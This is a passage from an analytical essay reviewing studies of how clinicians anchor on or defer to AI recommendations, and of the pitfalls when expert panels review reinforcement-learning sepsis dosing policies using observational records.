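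Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation helped because it prompted physicians to reconsider. In their view, a physician who sees a surprising recommendation goes back to the patient's data, notices something she had underrated, and changes her plan without adopting the AI's. The physicians' choices fit this explanation. The share who chose a plan right next to the AI's on the grid rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor, although not statistically significantly, and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good. With poor advice, the neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away.

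Physicians could have produced the same pattern by each moving one square towards the AI's recommendation, without reconsidering anything. Where the AI's advice was good, nearly half of unaided physicians were already on a neighbouring square, so one step would take them onto the AI's plan and the share choosing a neighbour would fall. Where the advice was poor, more of them started further away, so one step would leave them next to the AI's plan and the share would rise. Their decisions would improve if the best plan happened to lie between their usual choice and the AI's. The share who chose exactly what the AI recommended rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, by a similar amount whether the advice was good or poor, so physicians weren't very good at spotting bad advice.

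There is a little direct evidence that physicians reconsidered the case. Of the 158 who left comments, seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One wrote that it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". A better test would show some physicians a poor recommendation on one side of the best plan and others an equally poor one on the opposite side. Reconsidering the patient should help both groups, whereas moving towards the AI's recommendation would help only physicians whose usual choice was on the opposite side of the best plan from the recommendation they saw.

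### When is moving towards the AI a mistake?

Meeting the AI partway can be the most accurate thing to do, and the earlier formula for the best weight follows from how errors combine. Suppose the true value is t. The expert's unaided estimate is t + e and the AI's is t + u, where the errors e and u each average zero and are independent. If she gives the AI a weight of w, the error in her final estimate is (1 − w)e + wu. Its expected square is:

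(1 − w)² × var(expert) + w² × var(AI)

Here var(expert) and var(AI) are the variances of the two errors. To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, take the slope with respect to w and set it to zero:

−2(1 − w) × var(expert) + 2w × var(AI) = 0

w = var(expert) / (var(expert) + var(AI))

With equal variances, w, the best weight on the AI's estimate, is 0.5. If the expert and the AI are each typically off by 15 percentage points, the average of their estimates is typically off by 10.6, because their errors partly cancel. If the AI is instead typically off by 30 points, w is 225 / (225 + 900) = 0.2.

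An average weight of 0.51 is therefore not evidence of bias in itself. Rosbach and colleagues compare it with the 0.3 that people typically give to advice and the 0.54 that general practitioners gave an AI in a study of cancer risk. But whether 0.51 reflects bias depends on how accurate this AI was on these images compared with the pathologists, not on how much weight other people gave to other advice.

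Pathologists may also have been reasonable to give the AI more weight under time pressure. Without the AI, their average error was 13.6 points with unlimited time and 15.3 with the countdown, so the countdown made the variance of their errors about 27% larger. If the AI was as accurate as an unhurried pathologist, the best weight to give its answer would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. The weight they gave it rose by the same amount, from 0.48 to 0.54.

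When the expert and the AI tend to err in the same direction, the formula needs an extra term for the covariance of their errors, cov:

w = (var(expert) − cov) / (var(expert) + var(AI) − 2cov)

Averaging the expert's and the AI's answers helps less when their errors are correlated. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's answer stays at one half. If the AI's typical error is twice the expert's, the best weight falls from 0.2 when their errors are uncorrelated to zero when the correlation is 0.5. An expert who treats such an AI as an independent second opinion will rely on it too much.

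The best weight also depends on what the expert can know at the time. Rosbach and colleagues split their data after the fact and found a coefficient of 0.74 for the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first one, and 0.30 when it was further away. They take the 0.30 as a sign that participants could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions. But a pathologist who can't tell which suggestions are inaccurate has no reason to give them zero weight. (Part of the gap would also arise without any influence, because a fresh look at an image tends to correct a bad first estimate.)

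Even an expert who gives the AI's answer the best possible weight will sometimes abandon a correct answer. Suppose the true share is 20%, a pathologist says 22%, and the AI says 32%. If she moves halfway to the AI's answer, she ends at 27%, on the wrong side of the threshold. That alone doesn't make her method bad, since using the same weight will correct her mistakes in other cases. An expert would make a clearer mistake by giving the AI the same weight despite evidence that it is wrong, such as signs of internal bleeding in the patient for whom it recommends more noradrenaline.

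### Is it anchoring at all?

In the blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) argues that researchers use the term "anchoring bias" too freely. He criticizes *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), in which 47 lay people recruited online predicted whether school students would pass or fail a class. The participants used facts such as absences, past failures and hours of study, and they saw a simple statistical model's prediction before answering.

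Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the model was 85% accurate, and chose 15 practice cases that matched that figure. Participants then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each of 36 test cases. In eight of these, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, so the model was right in only 58.3% of the test cases. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The researchers concluded that people anchor on an AI's answer and that more time helps them adjust.

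Collins objects that the participants had good reason to trust the model, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and had arranged the practice cases to confirm this. He argues that people who used that information weren't biased, even if using it made their decisions worse. The experiment also can't distinguish someone who starts from the AI's answer and adjusts too little from someone who defers to it unless they see a clear reason not to. He also points out that the effect of time was barely significant and that the researchers hadn't preregistered their analysis.

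Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as giving the AI's prediction more weight than Bayes' rule allows, and this definition supports his main point. Suppose a student's record favours failing by 3 to 1, but the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 85% of the time, its prediction favours a pass by 0.85/0.15, or 5.7 to 1. The combined odds are 5.7/3, or 1.9 to 1 in favour of a pass, so an unbiased participant who believes the researchers' 85% figure should follow the AI. At an accuracy of 58.3%, the AI's prediction would favour a pass by only 1.4 to 1, and she should still predict that the student will fail.

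The same reasoning could explain the effect of time without anchoring. A participant with 25 seconds can read more of the student's record than one with 10. If the extra facts raise the odds that the student fails from 3:1 to 7:1, those odds outweigh the AI's 5.7:1, and the participant should now disagree with the AI.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues included a group that worked without the AI. Collins notes that this group did better than the others when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, so overall performance was about the same. Participants would have had to ignore the AI to avoid all harm from its mistakes, but they would then have lost the benefit of its correct answers.

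Collins also argues that people usually give AI advice too little weight. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This doesn't establish his claim, because people who do worse than a more accurate AI have probably deferred too little, but those who would have done better than the AI on their own may have deferred too much. The ear clinicians described earlier fit his view, since those who overruled the AI were usually wrong. Dratsch's radiologists are harder to reconcile with it, although ten correct suggestions in training had given them some reason to trust the supposed AI.

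### How to tell anchoring from deference

An expert defers to an AI when she moves towards its answer because she believes the answer is informative. Anchoring would move her towards a number even if she knew it was meaningless. To separate the two effects, researchers could show different groups of experts the same numbers and vary where they say the numbers came from.

In the sepsis example, half of the doctors would see a dose of 0.05 and half would see 0.20. Within each half, some would learn that the dose came from an AI and how accurate the AI really is. Others would draw the dose at random themselves, so they would have no reason to think it was a hint about the right answer. All the doctors would first say whether the right dose is higher or lower than the one shown, then give their own.

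Suppose that doctors who drew 0.20 prescribe 0.03 more on average than those who drew 0.05. That is 20% of the difference between the two numbers, and since the numbers were random, this effect is anchoring. If the gap between the two AI groups is 0.09, or 60%, the other 40 percentage points come from what the doctors believe about the AI. This subtraction assumes that the two influences add up, which may not be true.

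To test that assumption, researchers could also vary the AI's real accuracy and tell the doctors about it. Deference should grow as the AI becomes more accurate, while anchoring should stay much the same. If the researchers know the right doses, they could use the formula for the best weight to check whether the doctors' answers moved too much or too little overall. Another group should judge the cases twice without seeing any number, to measure how much doctors' answers vary without the AI's influence.

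The judges and lawyers in the sentencing studies saw numbers they knew were random, but no AI was involved. Rosbach, Dratsch, Sivaraman and their colleagues studied advice that doctors had reason to take seriously, and did not include a group that saw a random number. Their experiments therefore show that doctors move towards an AI's answer, but not how much of that movement is anchoring.

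## Does the wording of the task or the label on the advice matter?

Researchers can show every expert the same advice but tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. They can also keep the advice the same and change the question they ask about it, or what happens after the expert answers.

### The same advice under two labels

In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) asked 83 psychiatrists in Canada, most of them still in training, to read notes on four visits by an imaginary patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told about half of the psychiatrists that an AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and told the rest that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them. Two of the four recommendations went against clinical guidelines, including one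 to lower the dose of a drug that was working.

| What the psychiatrists rated (1 to 5) | Labelled as the psychiatrist's | Labelled as the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.48 | 3.07 |
| Recommendations that followed guidelines | 3.61 | 3.13 |
| Recommendations that went against guidelines | 1.86 | 1.75 |

The AI label lowered ratings of the good recommendations by about half a point. The difference for the bad ones could easily be due to chance. The test of whether the two gaps differed fell short of significance (p = 0.079), so the abstract's conclusion that psychiatrists marked the AI down only when it was right is a little too strong. The bad recommendations were also already near the bottom of the scale, so the label had little room to lower them.

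The psychiatrists may not have been biased. A patient's own psychiatrist has met the patient and may know things that aren't in the notes, so a reader could reasonably trust her recommendation more than an AI's. A fairer comparison would attribute the advice to a psychiatrist who had only read the notes.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in emergency or internal medicine, who read X-rays less often. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, labelled as the work of an AI or of an experienced radiologist. Human experts had produced all the advice, and for each doctor it was wrong in two of the eight cases. The radiologists rated advice about 0.5 points lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, and about 1 point lower when it was wrong. The other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly between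 the two labels.

The radiologists' preference did not reappear when the same team ran a similar experiment with 222 doctors, using only correct advice (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). On a seven-point scale, radiologists rated the advice 0.02 points higher under the AI label and the other doctors rated it 0.04 points lower. (According to the abstract, AI advice got higher ratings, but the results show no significant difference.) But radiologists felt surer of their diagnosis when the advice carried the AI label. Leaving out wrong advice probably doesn't explain the change, since the label's effect in the earlier experiment didn't detectably depend on whether the advice was right. All three experiments are also older than the AI systems doctors use now, so a panel's attitude to the label today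 could be quite different.

These experiments assigned the label at random. Results are much harder to interpret when participants guess who wrote the advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a 2025 study, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing its source and guessed who had written it. About 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written, regardless of who actually wrote it. They may have been prejudiced against AI, or they may have guessed that an expert wrote the advice because they thought it was good.

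### Do experts ignore advice they rate poorly?

In the 2021 X-ray experiment, the label changed radiologists' ratings but had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate under either label. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

The result does not rule out a moderate effect of the label on behaviour. Based on the figures that Gaube and colleagues report, the radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis differed between the labels by a factor of about 1.4 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 2.2).

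In the follow-up, doctors made more correct diagnoses overall when the advice was labelled as coming from AI, but they rated that advice no higher. The difference in diagnoses wasn't significant among radiologists or other doctors when each group was analysed separately. Because all the advice was correct, the overall result suggests that doctors followed it slightly more often when it had the AI label.

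Results for lay people are similarly mixed. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, gave online participants the same dating advice from ChatGPT but told some of them that another online worker had written it. Participants who knew it came from ChatGPT rated its quality lower (5.41 against 5.74) and were less inclined to recommend following it (5.32 against 5.72). But how people rate advice may differ from how they use it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) presents data from an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which lay people revised their answers by similar amounts whether they thought the advice came from a human or an AI.

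Ratings can also mislead when everyone knows that the advice comes from an AI. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists' behavior matched their ratings more closely. They reported little trust in the AI and rarely used it, switching to its correct answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases in which their own was wrong. None of the advice in that study was labeled as human, so the dermatologists might have ignored a colleague's advice just as often.

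The mismatch may arise partly because doctors don't want to look dependent on AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals read about a doctor treating diabetes. They rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 if the doctor used no AI, 4.99 if the doctor used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 if it was the main tool for making one. The clinicians were judging a colleague, not a piece of advice, but a reviewer who expects this reaction might praise the AI's dose less in front of a panel than in private.

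### Four questions about one dose

How much a label matters may depend on what researchers ask. In Maslej and colleagues' experiment, the label most affected psychiatrists' ratings of a summary's usefulness, their confidence in using the advice, and their agreement with a recommendation. It had less effect on their ratings of the summary's accuracy, and no significant effect on their judgments of whether it included the important information. Psychiatrists could check accuracy and completeness against the full note, but they may have relied on their general opinion of AI to judge usefulness. This analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the pattern is tentative and needs a proper test.

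Different wordings can also require different judgments. Suppose the reviewer of the septic patient's file thinks the patient had a 62% chance of survival on the logged dose of 0.10 and would have had a 60% chance on the AI's 0.20. She would have given 0.14, which she thinks would have raised the chance to 64%. She considers any dose acceptable if it gives at least a 58% chance of survival.

| Question | Her answer |
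|---|---|
| Is this acceptable? | Yes, because 60% is above 58% |
| Is this better than what was done? | No, because 60% is below 62% |
| What would you do? | Give 0.14 |
| What would happen if this were done? | The patient would have a 60% chance of survival |

Her beliefs are the same throughout. This isn't a framing effect, because the questions have different correct answers.

If the hospital asks only whether doses are acceptable, every dose a policy recommends could be approved and still be worse than current practice. An unacceptable dose can also be better than current practice. Suppose another patient needed at least 0.15 and the bedside doctor gave 0.02. An AI dose of 0.06 would probably be better than the doctor's but still unacceptable.

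The questions also expose the reviewer to different influences. To say whether 0.20 is better than the logged dose, she has to know that dose, which may anchor her. She can say what she would do without seeing either dose, but then the hospital learns only whether the AI matches her, not whether it is better. Asking what would happen is closest to what the hospital wants to know, but it calls for a counterfactual annotation, an expert's estimate of what would have followed from an action that was not taken, and she may not know the answer.

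Asking experts whether a recommendation is acceptable can produce very different results from asking whether they prefer it. A 2021 study by McIntosh and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* compared plans for treating prostate cancer with radiation. For each of 100 patients, a machine-learning program made one plan by finding similar cases among 99 earlier ones, and a human specialist made another. Oncologists judged both without knowing which was which. According to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a press release from the Toronto hospital network where the researchers worked, the oncologists found 89% of the machine's plans acceptable but preferred only 72% to the human ones. At least 17% of the machine's plans were therefore acceptable to the oncologists but not preferred.

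Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) make another comparison in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 fictional breast cases, each with an "AI" estimate of cancer risk that the researchers had made right or wrong. The trainees classified each finding and recommended what to do next. With wrong estimates, the share of correct recommendations fell from 84.0% to 67.3%, and the share of correct classifications fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, although the fall in classifications was not quite significant. The researchers conclude that AI errors affect decisions about what to do next more than classifications, but they did not test whether one fell more than the other.

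In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), Gurney, Miller and Pynadath had 400 lay people search for the best setting of two dials, first alone and then with a simple AI that controlled one dial. The task was the same for everyone, but some participants saw their scores as points gained and others as points lost. The researchers report that some participants, particularly those trying to avoid losses, relied too much on the AI and ended up with worse settings. We can only guess whether doctors would react the same way to "lives saved" and "lives lost" on a rating sheet.

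None of these studies randomly assigned experts to the four questions about the same recommendation. The oncologists' answers support the distinction between an acceptable plan and a better one, although each oncologist answered both questions. The other distinctions are supported only by argument. The dosing case shows that the answers can differ, but it is much harder to say how often they would on a real panel or which question experts answer most accurately.

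### When the answer decides the treatment

The reviewer of the septic patient's file can approve 0.20 without risk to anyone, since the patient is already dead. The radiotherapy study suggests that experts are more willing to accept a machine's recommendation when their choice has no consequences. Some of its patients had already finished treatment, while others were about to start and would receive whichever plan the oncologist chose. UHN reports that oncologists preferred the machine's plan for 83% of the patients who had finished treatment, but for only 61% of those about to start.

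The overall figure of 72% is halfway between these two, so each group probably had about 50 patients. With groups of that size, the true drop could be from about 5 to 39 percentage points. Acceptability seems to have changed much less. Gormely (2021), in *Machine learning model creates treatment plans for patients with prostate cancer*, an article from McIntosh's institute, says that 86% of the machine's plans were acceptable but oncologists selected only 60% for treatment.

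McIntosh told Gormely that there was "a hesitancy to accept the AI's plan" and that clinicians become more hesitant when lives are at stake. But if the oncologists couldn't tell which plan was the machine's, they couldn't have hesitated because a machine had made it. They may have recognised the machine's plans, which the researchers checked by asking them to guess which ones those were. Or the plans may have had features that the oncologists would tolerate on paper but not in a patient they were about to treat.

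The groups also contained different patients. They were similar in age and disease, but the researchers couldn't randomize which patients had already been treated. The human specialists may have taken more care over plans they knew would compete with a machine's. Even among patients about to start treatment, oncologists chose the machine's plan more often than the human one. If the two were equally good, one would expect them to choose each about half the time.

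The study still gives developers a reason not to assume that doctors treating patients will make the same choices as a panel reviewing old files. It doesn't show which judgments are more accurate. An oncologist may look more carefully at a plan she is about to use, but she may also choose the more familiar plan because it would be easier to defend if something went wrong.

### The effort of disagreeing

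A rating sheet can make one answer more work than another. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 American crowdworkers, who were not experts in the task. The crowdworkers checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, but the researchers had prepared the figures by hand. Each screen showed a table, a figure and the question "Is this correct?"

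Half of the participants could reject one of the AI's figures with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct figure. Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures. They missed more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for those who only had to click. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for attitudes, demographics and time spent on the task.

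Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so it can stay the same even when the kinds of mistakes change in a way that matters. In medicine, for example, approving a dangerous dose may be much worse than rejecting a good one. If a hospital asks reviewers to justify a dose only when they reject the AI's, approving becomes easier than rejecting. The hospital could avoid this by asking everyone for a dose and a reason.

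Beck and colleagues also found that people with a low opinion of AI were more accurate than people who liked it, because they missed fewer of its mistakes. The researchers measured attitudes a week earlier, but only for 1,230 of the participants. They could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain why they did better.

Sceptics also had an advantage because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of an AI's mistakes and accepts 70% of its correct answers, while an enthusiast catches 60% and accepts 75%. If four answers in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 66%. If only one in twenty is wrong, the sceptic is still right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast is right 74% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a hospital should fill its panel with sceptics, particularly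 if its AI is usually right.

Participants did about equally well on those seven figures whether the first three they saw were all correct or all wrong, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth had no clear effect. They caught 82% of misprinted numbers but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Intensive-care doctors know the rules of their own field much better than these participants knew emissions accounting, so they might miss fewer errors of that kind. But an experiment on crowdworkers can't show whether extra work would make doctors equally reluctant to object.

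## What goes wrong when experts review a policy they can see?

So far, the reviewer has judged one dose for one patient. A hospital that wants to use the system has to judge its whole policy, which assigns a dose to every possible patient. The hospital can't try an unproven policy on patients to measure survival, so the developers estimate the policy's value from old records. These estimates are fragile, so the developers ask experts to review the policy.

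### Why the records aren't enough

Most treatment policies for sepsis come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI that learns which sequences of decisions lead to good outcomes. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested one that chose a dose of fluids and a dose of vasopressor every four hours. They used importance sampling, a common method of off-policy evaluation, which gives each past patient a weight. To calculate it, one takes the following ratio for each decision in the patient's stay and multiplies the ratios together:

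probability that the policy would do what the doctor did / probability that doctors do it in that situation

If the policy always picks a single action, one disagreement with the doctors makes a patient's weight zero and drops that patient from the estimate. If the doctors' choices matched the policy's 70% of the time, independently at each decision, only about 1% of patients would have every choice match over 13 decisions, the average number in these records.

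Gottesman and colleagues tested the policy on 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 counted towards its score. Those 25 had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals instead of 13. Even for a policy of always doing what doctors most often did, only 167 patients counted. Under one version of the method, never giving fluids or vasopressors scored best, but only patients who had received neither counted towards that score, and they were less ill to begin with.

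Some developers use a simpler check, plotting the death rate against the gap between the logged dose and the policy's dose. The curve is often U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agree. This is weak evidence that the policy is right, because Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves from a policy that chose doses at random and from one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, which alone can produce much of the pattern.

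They advised researchers to avoid such measures and to ask clinicians whether the policy looks sensible. They did not discuss whether the clinicians' answers might be biased.

Developers still face these problems. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds that most studies develop policies from past data, and warns that a good score on such data is not evidence of better care. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) judges policies partly by whether patients did worse when their doctors departed from them. This test is open to the same objection as the U-shaped curve unless the analysis fully accounts for how ill the patients were. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports, among other measures, how often the policy agrees with doctors' logged decisions. Like a panel's agreement,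 this measure rewards a system for copying doctors' mistakes.

### What an open review can find

In an open review, clinicians see the policy's actions, usually beside the logged ones, and say whether those actions make sense. Some reviews hide which policy the actions came from. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023), six clinicians compared actions from learned policies with those of a policy trained to imitate doctors, without knowing which was which. The clinicians still saw the actions, so hiding the source could only remove prejudice for or against a particular policy.

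Clinicians can catch serious faults by reviewing a policy they can see. Some of the policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the algorithm had learned to associate aggressive treatment with death and had almost no data on what happens without it.

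Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, turned this kind of checking into a method. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis system described earlier, from the records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The system includes a model of how patients respond to treatment, which the researchers used to simulate what would happen to patients under its policy. They then chose cases where the policy was surprisingly aggressive or the predicted outcome surprisingly good, and compared the simulations with the patients' actual notes.

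One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her condition, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor dose of 0.13, more than the septic patient received. In most simulations, she left intensive care while still on the vasopressor, although doctors would normally wean a patient off it first. Another patient had died of respiratory failure with advanced lung cancer, yet in every simulation he was alive 90 days later, as if the right fluids and vasopressors could have saved him.

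Ji and colleagues then searched the whole dataset for the causes. Doctors had given the treatment recommended for the bypass patient to only six patients in her condition, all of whom survived. Of the 161 who got the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. Even if the aggressive treatment made no difference, there would be a 60% chance of all six surviving, so there was almost no evidence for the policy's preference. The policy often recommended aggressive treatments that doctors rarely gave. In the 100 patient states where the policy's choice was rarest, doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99, but the policy recommended one in 87.

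The faulty discharges were also widespread. Of the simulated patients who were discharged alive, 53% were still on a vasopressor, compared with 5% in the training records. This was partly because the developers had cut off long stays after 20 four-hour steps and recorded the cut-off as the end of the stay, so the model learned that even a critically ill patient's stay might suddenly end well.

This is good evidence that open review can find faults, because the researchers confirmed the faults in the data without relying on anyone's opinion of the two cases. It is much weaker evidence that a panel can grade a policy, because Ji and colleagues picked cases they suspected would reveal flaws, and they knew how both patients had fared. The bypass patient's smooth recovery without the drug probably made the recommendation look worse than it would have at the time.

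### How a visible dose becomes an approved policy

The first objection to open review is that the reviewer sees the policy's dose of 0.20 for the septic patient before she has settled on her own. In the earlier experiments, pathologists in a similar position moved about halfway towards an AI's estimate.

She then looks for reasons, and a very ill patient's file usually contains something to support a wide range of doses. This is the least certain part of the argument because it resembles selective accessibility, a theory of anchoring that has replicated poorly. But even if the theory is wrong, a reviewer has to look for reasons when the developers ask her whether a dose "makes sense".

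Reviewers may also see explanations for a policy's recommendations. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians treated real patients' cases with advice from the AI Clinician. Explanations made the clinicians find the system more useful and feel surer of their own decisions, but didn't seem to make them agree with it more often. If a panel reacts the same way, explanations could improve its opinion of a policy without improving its judgement of the doses.

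Next, the expert mistakes a plausible dose for a good one, although an acceptable dose can still be worse than the one the doctor gave.

The mistake is easier to make with a policy than with a single recommendation, because a policy's actions add up. Suppose 500 ml of fluid is defensible in any four-hour interval. Over 13 intervals, that comes to 6.5 litres, and too much fluid can damage organs. A panel that approves each dose separately could therefore approve a harmful course of treatment.

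Finally, the hospital applies the panel's verdict on a few cases to the whole policy. Ji and colleagues found that in 15 of 750 states, the policy chose something doctors did at most 1% of the time. A panel that reviewed 20 states at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of those 15. If the cases weren't chosen at random, developers could easily leave out all 15, or a critic could show only those.

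Policy blinding, in which experts judge possible doses without learning which one the policy recommends, would prevent the first step. It would not stop the hospital from generalising from badly chosen cases. Choosing cases at random would at least reduce that problem, even if experts could see the recommendation.

### The unfamiliar dose that might be better

Experts may also reject a good policy because its actions look strange. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". An AI's recommendations lead to better outcomes than usual care on average, but some are worse, and the doctor gets no context to help her tell them apart. She has to stop the harmful ones without stopping the improvements.

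Festor and colleagues tested the first half of that task. They had 38 doctors each treat six cases of sepsis in a mock intensive-care unit, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. The doctors chose doses, saw an AI's recommendation and chose again. They then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, and each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

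The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of those that specialists had considered safe. They were therefore fairly good at recognising doses that most specialists would consider dangerous. (The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes doctors who asked for senior help instead of stopping the dose.)

The experiment can't show whether doctors would recognise an unusual dose that was better than usual care. The researchers defined "unsafe" by distance from accepted practice, and the patient was a mannequin, so no outcome could show whether a doctor's decision was wrong. Suppose a policy departs sharply from usual care in 100 cases, doing harm in 60 and improving on usual care in 40. If doctors stopped 83% of the doses in each group, they would prevent about 50 harmful treatments and lose about 33 improvements.

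The doctors may have reacted more to the doses than to the patients. The 19 doctors whose eye movements the researchers could track glanced at the AI's screen 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe, but they did not glance significantly more often at the patient's chart or monitor. However, they had already examined the patient and may have remembered what they needed.

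Gottesman and colleagues doubted in 2018 that a policy learned from records would often contain an unfamiliar but better action, arguing that nobody should expect an AI to find an amazing treatment that doctors had never tried. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) adds that such data are more reliable for refining current practice than for discovering new treatments. This is because, as the bypass patient shows, the records include very few patients from whom to judge a rare action.

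But experts have rarely seen the unusual dose either, so they have the least experience where the statistics are weakest. Their understanding of physiology may be enough to rule out an absurd dose, but not to tell whether 0.20 saves more lives than 0.10. If the developers restrict the policy to common actions, as Gottesman and colleagues recommend, the statistical estimates improve. But then nearly everything the policy does will look reasonable to the panel, so its approval will add little information.

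### Doctors who had the outcomes in front of them

A panel might not correct its opinion of an AI even if it saw how patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 223 people, recruited online, who said they were practising doctors. The doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An "AI" had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

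The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the drug worked equally well in both groups, and in the second, with 118, it didn't work in either. At the end, the doctors rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct answer as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
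| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct effectiveness, both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors in the first experiment also rated the reliability of the AI's classification, but only once, after the last patient. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". The evidence may therefore have lowered their opinion without overturning it. The doctors in the second experiment did not rate the AI's reliability.

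In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions helped hide the AI's mistake. Because they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A doctor who compared those figures would have thought the AI was right. To see the mistake, she needed to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

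Even that comparison is too noisy to show whether the doctors were biased. A typical doctor treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, so few that the two recovery rates could easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance. The doctors' average ratings for the two groups differed by 18.5 points, and someone who began by trusting the AI could reasonably still believe in a difference of that size after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference, because the disease was unfamiliar and the doctors probably assumed that somebody had validated the AI.

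The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because a typical doctor treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, which is enough to see that the drug was far less effective than the ratings implied. Some doctors may have misread the question and rated how often treated patients recovered. That would explain why the "highly sensitive" ratings were close to 70 in both experiments, but not why the ratings for the other group were about 20 points lower.

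The study doesn't show whether these mistakes depended on the AI, because no group worked without the labels or received them from a human expert. In an earlier study by the same team, lay people made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers had not explicitly attributed to an AI.

The experiments resemble a policy review in that doctors saw an AI's output, received evidence against it and, in the first experiment, judged its reliability. But this AI sorted patients and didn't recommend doses, and the doctors chose what evidence they would see because they were treating the patients. Vinas's doctors could withhold the drug from a "highly sensitive" patient and see what happened. A review panel can't test alternatives this way, because the septic patient's file shows only what happened after the dose of 0.10. Outcomes in the files are therefore unlikely to be enough to correct a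 panel's mistaken opinion of a policy, and they may add outcome bias.

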